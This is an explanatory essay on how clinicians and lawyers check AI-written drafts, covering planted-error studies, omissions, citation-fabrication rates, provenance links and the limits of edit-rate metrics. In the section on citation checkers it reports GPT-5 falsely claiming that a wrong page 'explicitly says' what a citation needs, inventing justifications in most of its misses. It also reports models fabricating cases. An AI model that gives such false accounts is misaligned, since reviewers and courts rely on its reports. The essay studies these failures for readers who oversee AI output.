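A hospital course has plenty of reference material, but the reviewer may not know it. According to *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), a clinician who has just seen a patient already has a picture of the case, and a visit summary mainly helps them recall it. A summary of a long record may be a clinician's first encounter with the patient. Without a picture to compare it with, they can struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a model error. The paper is about records that cover years of care, but a doctor who inherits a patient on the last day of a long admission is in much the same position.

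Suppose a draft hospital course reads "blood thinner stopped three days before surgery". The surgeon's clinic letter gives five days, but the admission note gives three because the patient forgot the instruction and took the tablets for two more days. A reviewer who finds only the clinic letter will wrongly change three days to five. To avoid this, the reviewer has to find both entries and work out that the letter records the plan and the note records what happened.

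Reading the patient's record to check a draft takes time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed more than seven minutes on average to read and take in a simulated primary care record, in a country where a standard appointment lasts ten minutes. A hospital chart can be much longer.

The drafts need checking. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot in which GPT-4o drafted histories from patients' records, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer tools may well do better, but a reviewer still has to read the same chart to check their drafts.

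### A reply with no source text

Suppose a patient waiting for surgery asks through the portal when to stop their blood thinner, and the model drafts a reply with "three days before". If the chart includes a letter from the surgeon specifying five days, the reviewer can check the draft against it. Often there is no such letter, so the reviewer can't simply compare two texts. They have to work out the answer from the name of the drug, the date and type of operation and the latest kidney results in the chart, along with what they know about the drug.

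Some drafting systems do not have access to the patient's chart. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes models that were trained on a medical center's past replies and received only the patient's message. The researchers note that some questions require knowing the patient's medications or history, and that old replies will not reflect later changes in clinical guidelines. Such a model could repeat advice that was correct when a doctor gave it but is now outdated.

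Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in replies like these in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the researchers checked whether each physician removed them before sending the reply. Each faulty draft was left uncorrected by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent without any edits. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

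The study can't show that the missing source text caused the physicians to miss errors, because no group of physicians had a text with the right answer beside the draft. Translators who did have a source text, but no highlighting, still missed 56% of the planted errors in one experiment and 38% in another. The errors and tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but a good part of the two thirds of errors that physicians missed might reflect the ordinary rate at which busy people miss things in a well-written draft. Without a source text, a physician who does become suspicious still has to work out the right answer.

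*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used the drafts infrequently and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. A clinician can shorten a reply or make it warmer and still leave the wrong number of days in place, so these results are not necessarily more reassuring than the simulation's.

### Why omissions are the hardest to see

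An omission is harder to notice than a wrong number, which at least appears in the draft. For example, the hospital course might give the right number of days but leave out the surgeon's instruction not to restart the blood thinner until a wound drain has come out. The text reads well and everything in it is true, so to notice the omission, the reviewer has to go through the chart and ask whether each item belongs in the draft.

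Post-editors also check for omissions, but a summary is supposed to leave out most of the chart. A missing sentence is therefore an error only if it was important, and clinicians don't always agree on that. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had two clinicians independently mark what was missing from model-written summaries. Their agreement was 0.85 for hospital courses and 0.72 for visit summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement.

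Omissions are also common. In figures that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI notes wrongly left out something from 3.45% of the sentences in visit transcripts, and 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained a fabrication. The two percentages have different bases, so they aren't directly comparable. The researchers rated 44% of the fabrications as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

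Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 chart summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and fabricated or wrong information five times. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned this. The tool used a 2023 model that could take in only a few notes at once, which explains some of the gaps. Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than fabrications. If they are right, the 46 may be an undercount, since it includes only what the physicians noticed.

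Bedi and colleagues offer a more direct measurement. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians with the source text in front of them found 50.4% of the omissions. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, who knew they were looking for omissions, so clinicians on an ordinary ward would probably find fewer.

Clinicians also leave things out when they write notes from scratch. In a nursing study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, half of the patient problems discussed aloud were missing from the written record. They also report that AI omitted less than clinicians did in a direct comparison, though it fabricated more and included more unnecessary detail. So a draft with gaps can still be more complete than the note it replaces. But writing the note at least gives a doctor the chance to consider each omission, which they may not get when editing a draft because they may never learn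 what the model left out.

### Links from the draft to the chart

Software can try to give clinicians the alignment between draft and source that translators have. If each statement in a hospital course linked to the chart entry behind it, a reviewer who doubted "three days" could click on it and read the admission note.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries that included references to the underlying notes. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight heart failure patients. For half the patients they had only the record, and for the other half they also had a summary. Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, and the average time was 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians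 liked the references but found it a nuisance to scroll to the bottom of the page for them.

When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. That was reasonable if the summaries were mostly right, as the results suggest. But the researchers did not plant any errors, so the experiment can't show whether the physicians would have followed a reference when the summary was wrong.

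In the interface built by Parambath and colleagues, clicking on any sentence of a summary opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the supporting sentence and highlights it. This resembles the two-column table of translation software, except that the second column appears only on request. The 46 clinicians who tried the interface on invented charts gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and several said that it made the summary easier to trust. The study did not test whether it made them better at finding errors.

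The links warrant some caution because they are based on similarity. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links each summary sentence to the sentence in the original note whose numbers are most similar. If the similarity is at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, it classes the summary sentence as verified. "Blood thinner stopped three days before surgery" and "Blood thinner stopped five days before surgery" differ by one word, so a summary that gave the wrong number would very likely be classed as verified. A clinician who took the link as proof would miss the discrepancy, which is obvious on clicking through to the note.

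*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, distinguishes whether a claim has a citation from two things a reader might assume from it: that the quoted words occur in the source, and that they fully support the claim. It warns that citations can create a false sense of validation, and that professionals may not have time to check them. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, add that links help only a reviewer who also has the expertise to judge the evidence and the authority to act on it. For example, a junior doctor who follows links to two conflicting entries may still need to ask the surgeon.

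Links from the draft, like highlights, don't help a clinician notice that the instruction about the wound drain is missing. To find omissions, the software has to start from the chart, as Bedi and colleagues' system does. A second model rates each sentence of the source for its importance and for how well the summary covers it, and marks those that seem important and missing. With these marks, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that the clinicians detected themselves rose less, to 60.3%.

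But the system has to mark a lot of text to catch most omissions. It was set to leave no more than 15% of omissions unmarked on average. For visit summaries, that meant marking about 15 of the 52 sentences in a typical conversation. For discharge summaries drawn from many notes, it meant marking 236 of 359 sentences, or about two thirds of the source, which saves the reviewer little reading. The marks are therefore less useful for long admissions, where the reviewer knows least, than for visit notes, where the clinician was in the room.

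The links for the portal reply would have to lead outside the chart. They could take the reviewer to the drug's name, the kidney results and a guideline on when to stop that drug before surgery. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the guideline applies to this patient and operation, and whether the surgeon had a reason to want something else.

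## What a lawyer can check a draft against

A portal reply usually reaches the reviewer without links to the evidence behind it. A court brief contains such links, because lawyers cite statutes and earlier court decisions to support statements of law. These citations resemble the alignment that translators get from the two-column table. But translation software fills the left column with the real source text, while a model drafting a brief writes both the statement and the citation, and can make up either one.

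American lawyers cite cases in a standard form. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. The court's written decision, called an opinion, starts on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a series of law reports, and the cited passage is on page 767. The parentheses give the court and the year. Any of these details can be wrong, and a reader can check each one separately.

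### Five layers of a brief

Suppose the patient from the earlier examples stopped taking the blood thinner too late, bled heavily during surgery and later sued the hospital. The hospital's lawyer asks a model to draft a brief arguing that the patient missed the deadline to sue. One sentence reads: "The two-year limit runs from the date of the operation, even if the patient learned of the mistake later." It cites page 523 of a case we'll call *Smith v. Lakeside Hospital*. The lawyer has five questions to answer.

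1. Does the case exist? The lawyer looks up the volume and page in a legal database and sees whether *Smith* is there.
2. Are the quotation and the page right? The lawyer opens the opinion at page 523 and compares the words.
3. Does the case support the sentence? The lawyer has to read enough to know what the court decided. The words on page 523 might be the losing side's argument, which the court goes on to reject. A later decision might also have overruled *Smith*.
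4. Is anything missing? Perhaps the state's highest court held last year that the two years start when the patient learns of the mistake. Nothing in the draft points to that decision, so the lawyer has to search for it.
5. Is this the best argument for the client? The hospital might do better to argue that something else caused the bleeding. The lawyer has no text to check this against.

The first two questions have definite answers, and the third usually does too, though it takes some judgment. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), legal analysts with litigation experience judged whether citations supported the statements attached to them. All three analysts gave the same answer for nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs.

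Finding a definite answer still takes time. Each citation in a brief can lead to a different opinion, and reading one opinion may not help with the next, whereas a post-editor works through a single source text. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations in 193 pages.

### Cases that do not exist

Liu and colleagues tested how often ChatGPT models invent cases. They wrote 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations. They gave the prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which had been the default in the free version, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another, so the count covers only the first of the lawyer's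 five questions.

The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are free, general-purpose models from a year or more ago, so the figures are a poor estimate of how often a law firm's current software fabricates citations.

Even a low fabrication rate adds up over a whole document. If each citation had the same independent chance of being false, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lowest rate and an 87% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. The lawyer doesn't know which citations are false, so a better model doesn't reduce the number that need to be looked up.

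It may even increase it, because the newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Other courts and lawyers had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. An experienced lawyer may recognize a landmark case from memory, but will have to look up an obscure one.

The wording of a draft gives little warning that a citation is wrong. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described legal problems from real court opinions to 21 models without a search tool and asked for the authorities the court had relied on. No model scored above 7 out of 100. When the models failed at this task and a related one, their answers rarely expressed uncertainty. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the poor answers named a specific case or citation.

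### Real cases that do not support the sentence

Legal research companies try to prevent fabrication by having the software search a database and give the model the documents it finds. Some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products between March and May 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI met that definition, as did one in three from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, so they contained more statements that could be wrong.

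The companies have had more than two years to improve these products, so the rates are out of date, and the kinds of error are more useful to know. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. It also reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI presented an older California decision as good law and cited in support the case that had overturned it. In all three examples, a lawyer who only looked up the citation would have found a real case.

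A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had the same experience with the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. If asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, a tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case, but the opinion would not support the answer. Other defenders in the study also found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

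*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A misstated ruling is the same kind of error as "three days" in the patient instructions. If prediction 3 is right, better search tools will leave lawyers with fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be the fluent kind that reviewers miss.

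### Software that checks citations

Much of this checking is repetitive, so researchers have tried to automate it. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and inserted errors of five types into half of them. They added 300 statements about court rulings, written by language models and mostly wrong. They then had AI agents use web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, to look for the errors in a test set of 390 items. The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5, running in the researchers' own software, with a newer model, Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

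| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case names caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page references caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors caught | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flagged passages that were errors | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught more errors of every type, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no error. The F1 score, which combines the last two rows and falls sharply if either is low, was 55.0% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for Claude Code. For both tools, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged passages in a normal brief, because the researchers planted far more errors than such a brief is likely to contain.

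The agents had trouble with page references partly because free copies of opinions often leave out the page numbers of the printed reports. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Page numbers are easier to find in commercial databases, so a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription would not have that problem.

Models also miss wrong citations when they have the text of the cited page. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or kept the case and changed the page. Verma then gave the models the text of the cited page and asked only whether it supported the statement. Fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.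 Some of the changed pages may still have supported the statement, so the true rates for wrong pages could be a little higher.

In one example, a court had quoted an earlier case, about a casino company's statements to investors, to support the idea that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the reference from page 364 to page 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. It invented a justification like this in about two thirds of its misses. A lawyer who read the model's explanation instead of the page would be more confident in a bad citation.

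The models seem to accept a page because it is on the right topic. The similarity scores that linked summaries to patients' charts had the same weakness. Telling the models to look for the quoted words and for support on that exact page helped, but it also made them wrongly flag more valid citations. With this instruction and extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 73% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 60%, but it also flagged 20% of valid citations, up from 13%.

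For prediction 6, the translation experiments suggested that marking suspect passages helps people catch serious errors if the software marks most of those errors and not too much else. Citation checkers already come close to marking every invented case, and a lawyer can check most of the marked citations with one lookup. The checkers are much less reliable at detecting when a real case doesn't support the sentence that cites it, so a lawyer may mistake an unmarked citation for a checked one. Neither study tested whether lawyers catch more errors with such a tool.

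GPT-5 also found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin* and volume 587 for volume 567. The lawyers who wrote these briefs for federal appeals courts had missed them, so human citation checking was imperfect before anyone used a language model. Unlike a fabricated citation, though, a citation with a typo refers to a real case, which a reader can usually find with a little effort.

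### What the draft leaves out

If the state's highest court has ruled against the hospital's argument and the draft doesn't mention it, checking every citation will not reveal the problem. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. The paper cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore binding appeals court decisions. American ethics rules also require lawyers to tell the court about a binding decision directly against their client's position if the other side hasn't, so the omission can breach the lawyer's duty as well as weaken the brief.

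Clinicians have a similar problem with hospital courses, but a doctor with enough time could read the whole chart and know that nothing else was in the record. A lawyer cannot read all the case law, so they stop searching when another search seems unlikely to turn up anything new.

Even after the court has ruled, nobody can list everything the brief should have cited. Chen and colleagues scored models against the authorities cited in the court's opinion, but they point out that these are not the only acceptable answers, since a different set of cases might have supported the same result just as well.

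Automatic checkers also do worst on omissions, at least in one test outside law. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Briefs are a different kind of document, but a decision missing from a brief also leaves no wrong words for a checker to find.

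The fifth question, whether this is the best argument, has no reference text to check against. Williams describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers to contract law questions with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's for teaching students. The study measured that preference, not whether the answers were correct. A senior lawyer reviewing a brief for strategy makes the same sort of judgment, and another might reasonably disagree.

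### Deposition summaries and contracts

Some legal drafts are easier to check, such as summaries of depositions. In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before the trial, and a court reporter produces a transcript with numbered pages and lines. A model can summarize the transcript and cite a page and line for each statement. The reviewer has the transcript in the file, so they know it exists and can check each statement by turning to the cited line.

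A lawyer can check a summary of testimony against the transcript, but this still requires some reading. Suppose the surgeon testifies on page 40 that patients stop the blood thinner three days before an operation, and explains on page 212 that this patient needed five. A summary that gives three days and cites page 40 has a correct reference but misstates the testimony. To find this error, or an admission by the surgeon that the summary left out, the reviewer may have to read the whole transcript. That could take hours, but it has an end, unlike a search for contrary case law. What belongs in the summary depends on what the lawyer plans to argue, so two lawyers in the same case would want different summaries.

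Contracts usually cite few cases, if any, but a lawyer can check the draft against a term sheet, a short list of the main points the parties have agreed. Suppose a hospital is buying ambient scribe software and the term sheet requires the supplier to delete recordings after 30 days. If the draft contract allows 90 days, the lawyer can find and correct the number much as a post-editor would.

Many clients also have a list of standard positions, such as never accepting a limit on the supplier's liability for leaked patient data. The list makes omissions easier to find, because the lawyer can check the draft for each item, as a post-editor checks a translation against its source.

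Neither document covers everything in the contract. The term sheet may have ten points and the contract fifty clauses. The lawyer still has to judge whether two clauses conflict, or how a clause would apply to something the parties haven't thought of, such as a patient who asks to keep a recording. The parts of a contract that the documents cover are easier to check than a brief, but these other judgments are about as open as the choice of argument in a brief.

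### Was checking hard, or did lawyers skip it?

Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, no matter who or what drafted it. Williams describes how recent rules apply this duty to AI. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer may do less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. New York's courts adopted a model rule, effective June 2026, that individual judges can choose to apply. It requires anyone who files a document to review AI-assisted material carefully and independently confirm that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

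The New York and Florida rules are most specific about the first layers, where the answer is definite. The bar association's advice is harder to follow, because a lawyer can safely reduce checking only by knowing how often a tool makes a particular kind of error. Williams argues that nobody has gathered this evidence for most legal tasks.

False citations keep reaching the courts despite the rules. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings that contained them, partly by using *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. By October 10, 2026, the database had 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. Many involve people who represent themselves. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed the American cases up to October 2025 and found 160 involving self-represented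 people and 114 involving lawyers.

One explanation is that the lawyers found checking too hard. They might not have had a good database, for example. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were lawyers working alone, and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search, and the free alternative has gaps. CourtListener did not recognize about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, so a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. (The figures for small firms should not count for too much, since small firms dominate the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare the sample with the profession as a whole.)

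The other explanation, that nobody checked, is much more convincing for invented cases. A lawyer who cannot find a case can leave it out without having to prove it fake. In a Texas case described in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the only real case in a lawyer's brief was one the opposing lawyer had supplied. Looking up almost any of the others would have revealed the problem.

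The lawyers' accounts are mostly consistent with this. Liu and colleagues report that some told the court they had not had time to check. In the early cases, lawyers repeatedly claimed that they had not known AI could make things up, or that they had thought it was a legal database like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). These are excuses from people facing punishment, but the database excuse is plausible. Someone who believes that ChatGPT retrieves cases from a database has little reason to suspect that a case might not exist.

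Lawyers who know they must verify AI output don't always do it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams discusses, the firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, and one of them filed fabricated material anyway. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of Indian law students which suggests that experience may matter more than knowing the rule. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who never had. The survey can't show which came first, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. But if people learn to check mainly by encountering fabrications, lawyers will tend to check less as the tools improve.

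A lawyer could look up every citation, confirm that every case is real and still file a brief that misstates what a court decided. The difficulty of checking probably explains more of these errors than it does citations to nonexistent cases, but court decisions about faulty filings are weak evidence of this. A judge or an opponent can show in minutes that a case does not exist, while showing that someone has misread a real one takes longer and leaves more room for argument. Those decisions therefore probably overstate the share of errors that were easy to catch.

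### No detection rate for lawyers

A list of filings that went wrong cannot show how well lawyers review drafts. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compared an earlier count of about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. It adds that the count includes only the errors that somebody caught. The comparison also doesn't show how many filings involved AI. When a lawyer finds a fabricated case in a draft and deletes it, the court never learns of it. Calculating a detection rate would require counting both the errors that lawyers removed and the errors that they missed.

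Other readers miss false citations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case that Verma describes, a California appeals court punished a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to make that lawyer pay the other side. The opposing lawyers had not alerted the court and seem to have learned of the fabrications only from the court itself. Evidently a court can't rely on opposing lawyers to check every citation. Judges have made mistakes as well. According to Bloomberg Government, the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings.

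Researchers can measure detection by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch, as they have done with translators and physicians. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with lawyers or judges' clerks. Williams likewise found that studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, not how likely a reviewer is to notice. Experiments with law students have had other aims. For example, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI summaries and highlighting made 206 students more efficient.

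The closest substitute is the small exercise that Verma used to validate the test items. The three analysts' judgments matched the expected answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, and some of the mismatches may have been faults in the items. So people with legal experience can usually tell whether a citation supports a statement when asked. But the analysts were asked about each of the 23 citations in each set, while a lawyer with a finished brief and a deadline has to decide which citations to open.

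The detection rates of translators and physicians are therefore a weak guide to those of lawyers, which could vary widely by layer. Researchers could test this by planting errors in several layers of the same brief. A lawyer who looked up every case name would catch all the invented cases but could still fail to notice that the model left out the decision on the two-year limit.

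## How much an edit rate reveals when many versions would do

Researchers can find out how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in the drafts, but few hospitals or law firms will do that every month. Edit rates are much easier to collect. If the software keeps both the draft and the finished text, a program can calculate how much each reviewer changed in each document. A low rate seems to show that the drafts are good.

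Prediction 5 was that the amount of editing shows how good the draft was. This is roughly true in translation if editors follow certain rules. Clinicians and lawyers have no reason to follow those rules, and the texts they edit could be acceptably written in many more ways than a translation could.

### Counting words and counting characters

HTER counts words:

HTER = (words inserted + words deleted + words replaced + passages moved) ÷ words in the corrected text

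Moving a passage counts as one edit, however long the passage is and however far it moves. When Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) introduced the measure in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, they divided the number of edits by the average length of existing human translations of the same text. They worried that editors could otherwise deliberately lower their scores by writing long corrections. Dividing by the length of the corrected text is more practical because most post-editing jobs have no other translation to measure.

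Some hospital studies count characters instead. They use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other:

Character edit rate = Levenshtein distance ÷ characters in the longer text

In the blood-thinner instruction, correcting "three" to "five" changes one word of nine (11%) and 4 characters of 57 (7%). Writing "3" instead of "three" also changes one word but takes 5 character edits (9%). By the character formula, a pointless change of style scores higher than correcting the number of days.

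The two formulas can also give very different rates for the same edit. Suppose a clinician moves a 50-word paragraph from the top of a 500-word note to the bottom. HTER counts the move as one edit, or 0.2%. The character formula counts it as a deletion and an insertion, which can come to 20%. If the clinician instead deletes half of the note, HTER divides 250 deletions by the 250 remaining words and gives 100%, while the character formula gives about 50%. Edit rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

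### The conditions under which HTER works

An example from Snover and colleagues shows why the editor matters so much. A human translator had written "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The engine's version was "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". It takes four edits to turn the second sentence into the first, which has 13 words, so the edit rate is 31%. But the engine's sentence is good English and lacks only the word "American". An editor who added only that word would have an edit rate of 8%.

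HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate) is meant to count only the edits a translation needs. An editor corrects the engine's output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and a program counts the corrections. On 100 sentences that two engines translated from Arabic, the average rate was 33.5%, compared with 49.6% when the program measured the distance to the closest of four existing translations. About a third of the apparent faults were therefore just differences between acceptable wordings.

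To get this result, Snover and colleagues had to coach their editors to change as little as possible. They explain that without coaching, editors would do whatever was easiest, such as copying one of the existing translations, and the scores would be much higher.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, thought the original evidence for HTER was thin because it came from one language pair and two engines, one good and one poor. They tested it on nine language pairs and output from 131 systems. Volunteers corrected each translation without coaching, but were still instructed to make as few changes as possible and to match the meaning of a reference translation. Each uncorrected translation also received at least 15 quality ratings from other people.

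The correlation between HTER and the quality ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that HTER accounts for between 29% and 61% of the variation in the ratings, which makes it a useful but far from perfect measure of quality. When the program compared the output with the existing reference translation instead of the corrected text, the correlations fell to between 0.04 and 0.51.

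So prediction 5 holds moderately well for translation when the source fixes the meaning and the editor makes only necessary changes. But a doctor editing a draft note isn't told to change as little as possible, and neither the recording nor the chart determines what the note should contain. A hospital course might cover the blood thinner in one sentence or three, or omit it because nothing went wrong.

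### The same edit rate with different errors

What a patient or a judge needs to know is how many errors are left after the review. That depends on three numbers:

Errors in the finished text = errors in the draft × (1 − detection rate) + errors the editor adds

The detection rate is the share of the draft's errors that the editor notices and corrects. Multiplying the number of errors in the draft by the share left uncorrected gives the number of retained errors. Neither the number of errors in the draft, the detection rate, nor the number of retained errors can be worked out from an edit rate.

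Suppose four reviewers each edit a 500-word draft. Correcting an error means replacing five words, and nobody adds new errors.

| Reviewer | Errors in the draft | Errors corrected | Other words rewritten | Edit rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8% | 2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 30 | 8% | 8 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0 |

Reviewers A and B both changed 40 words, but 30 of B's changes were stylistic, and B left four times as many errors as A. C and D both changed 10 words, an edit rate of 2%. A hospital that took that rate as a sign of good drafts would be right about D's draft but badly wrong about C's.

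Omissions distort the rate further. If a draft leaves out a 15-word warning about restarting the blood thinner, a reviewer who notices has to add it, which raises the edit rate by about three percentage points. The draft therefore gets a better score if the reviewer misses the omission.

The edit rate can fall even as the finished texts get worse. Suppose a new model halves the number of errors from ten to five, but the reviewer, finding fewer errors, pays less attention and catches 50% of them instead of 80%. The edit rate falls from 8% to 2.5%, but the average number of errors left rises from 2 to 2.5. If the reviewer's attention dropped less, fewer errors could remain than with the old model, and the edit rate would still fall.

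Snover and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. After the first round of editing, they had other people check the corrected sentences, and these checkers changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average. Almost all of the changes fixed small errors that the first editors had missed, such as wrong verb forms. The changes raised the HTER scores, so the missed errors had made the engines look better than they were.

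### Literary translation

Fiction is the kind of translation closest to open-ended writing. The source still determines the plot, but the translator has to find a voice, and invented words and jokes have no standard translation.

In *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), four professional literary translators worked on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Each translated one passage into Italian from scratch and post-edited drafts of three others, produced by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model trained on fiction. The translators' HTER scores for GPT-4's drafts ranged from 29.9% to 66.5%.

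The passages differed, which may explain part of that range. But the same translator had the lowest score for GPT-4 and for the other two models, each time on a different passage, which suggests that the translator mattered too. Castaldo and colleagues think this person may have chosen to edit lightly or been more willing to accept a fluent sentence.

Some of the edits replaced wording that was already acceptable. For "She's got her own ideas", GPT-4 produced a nearly literal Italian version, and the post-editor replaced it with the Italian for "We have different opinions on the matter". Another professional, translating the same passage from scratch, had written *Ha le sue idee*, almost the same as GPT-4's version. HTER still scores GPT-4's sentence as badly flawed because the post-editor replaced it.

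Sometimes the machine did make an error, and the editor could correct it in many ways. Atwood calls the cities "the pleeblands". The smaller model translated this as the ordinary Italian word for the common people, with the wrong article. The post-editor changed it to "lands of plebelandia", while the translator working from scratch invented *plebopoli*. The edit rate for this sentence depends on which invented name the editor prefers.

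Drafts with similar edit rates can also take very different amounts of work. GPT-3.5's drafts had the lowest HTER for the whole text, 52%, compared with 54% for GPT-4's, but they took the translators 120 minutes in total, compared with 64 for GPT-4's. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's errors were harder to correct, but with only four translators that is a guess.

### An early warning from weather forecasts

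Weather forecasters were editing computer-written drafts two decades before ambient scribes. In 2003, a program called SumTime-Mousam turned tables of predicted wind, waves and cloud into draft forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Forecasters at Weathernews edited the drafts before clients received them. The program's developers compared 2,728 drafts from that summer, about a million words, with the edited versions.

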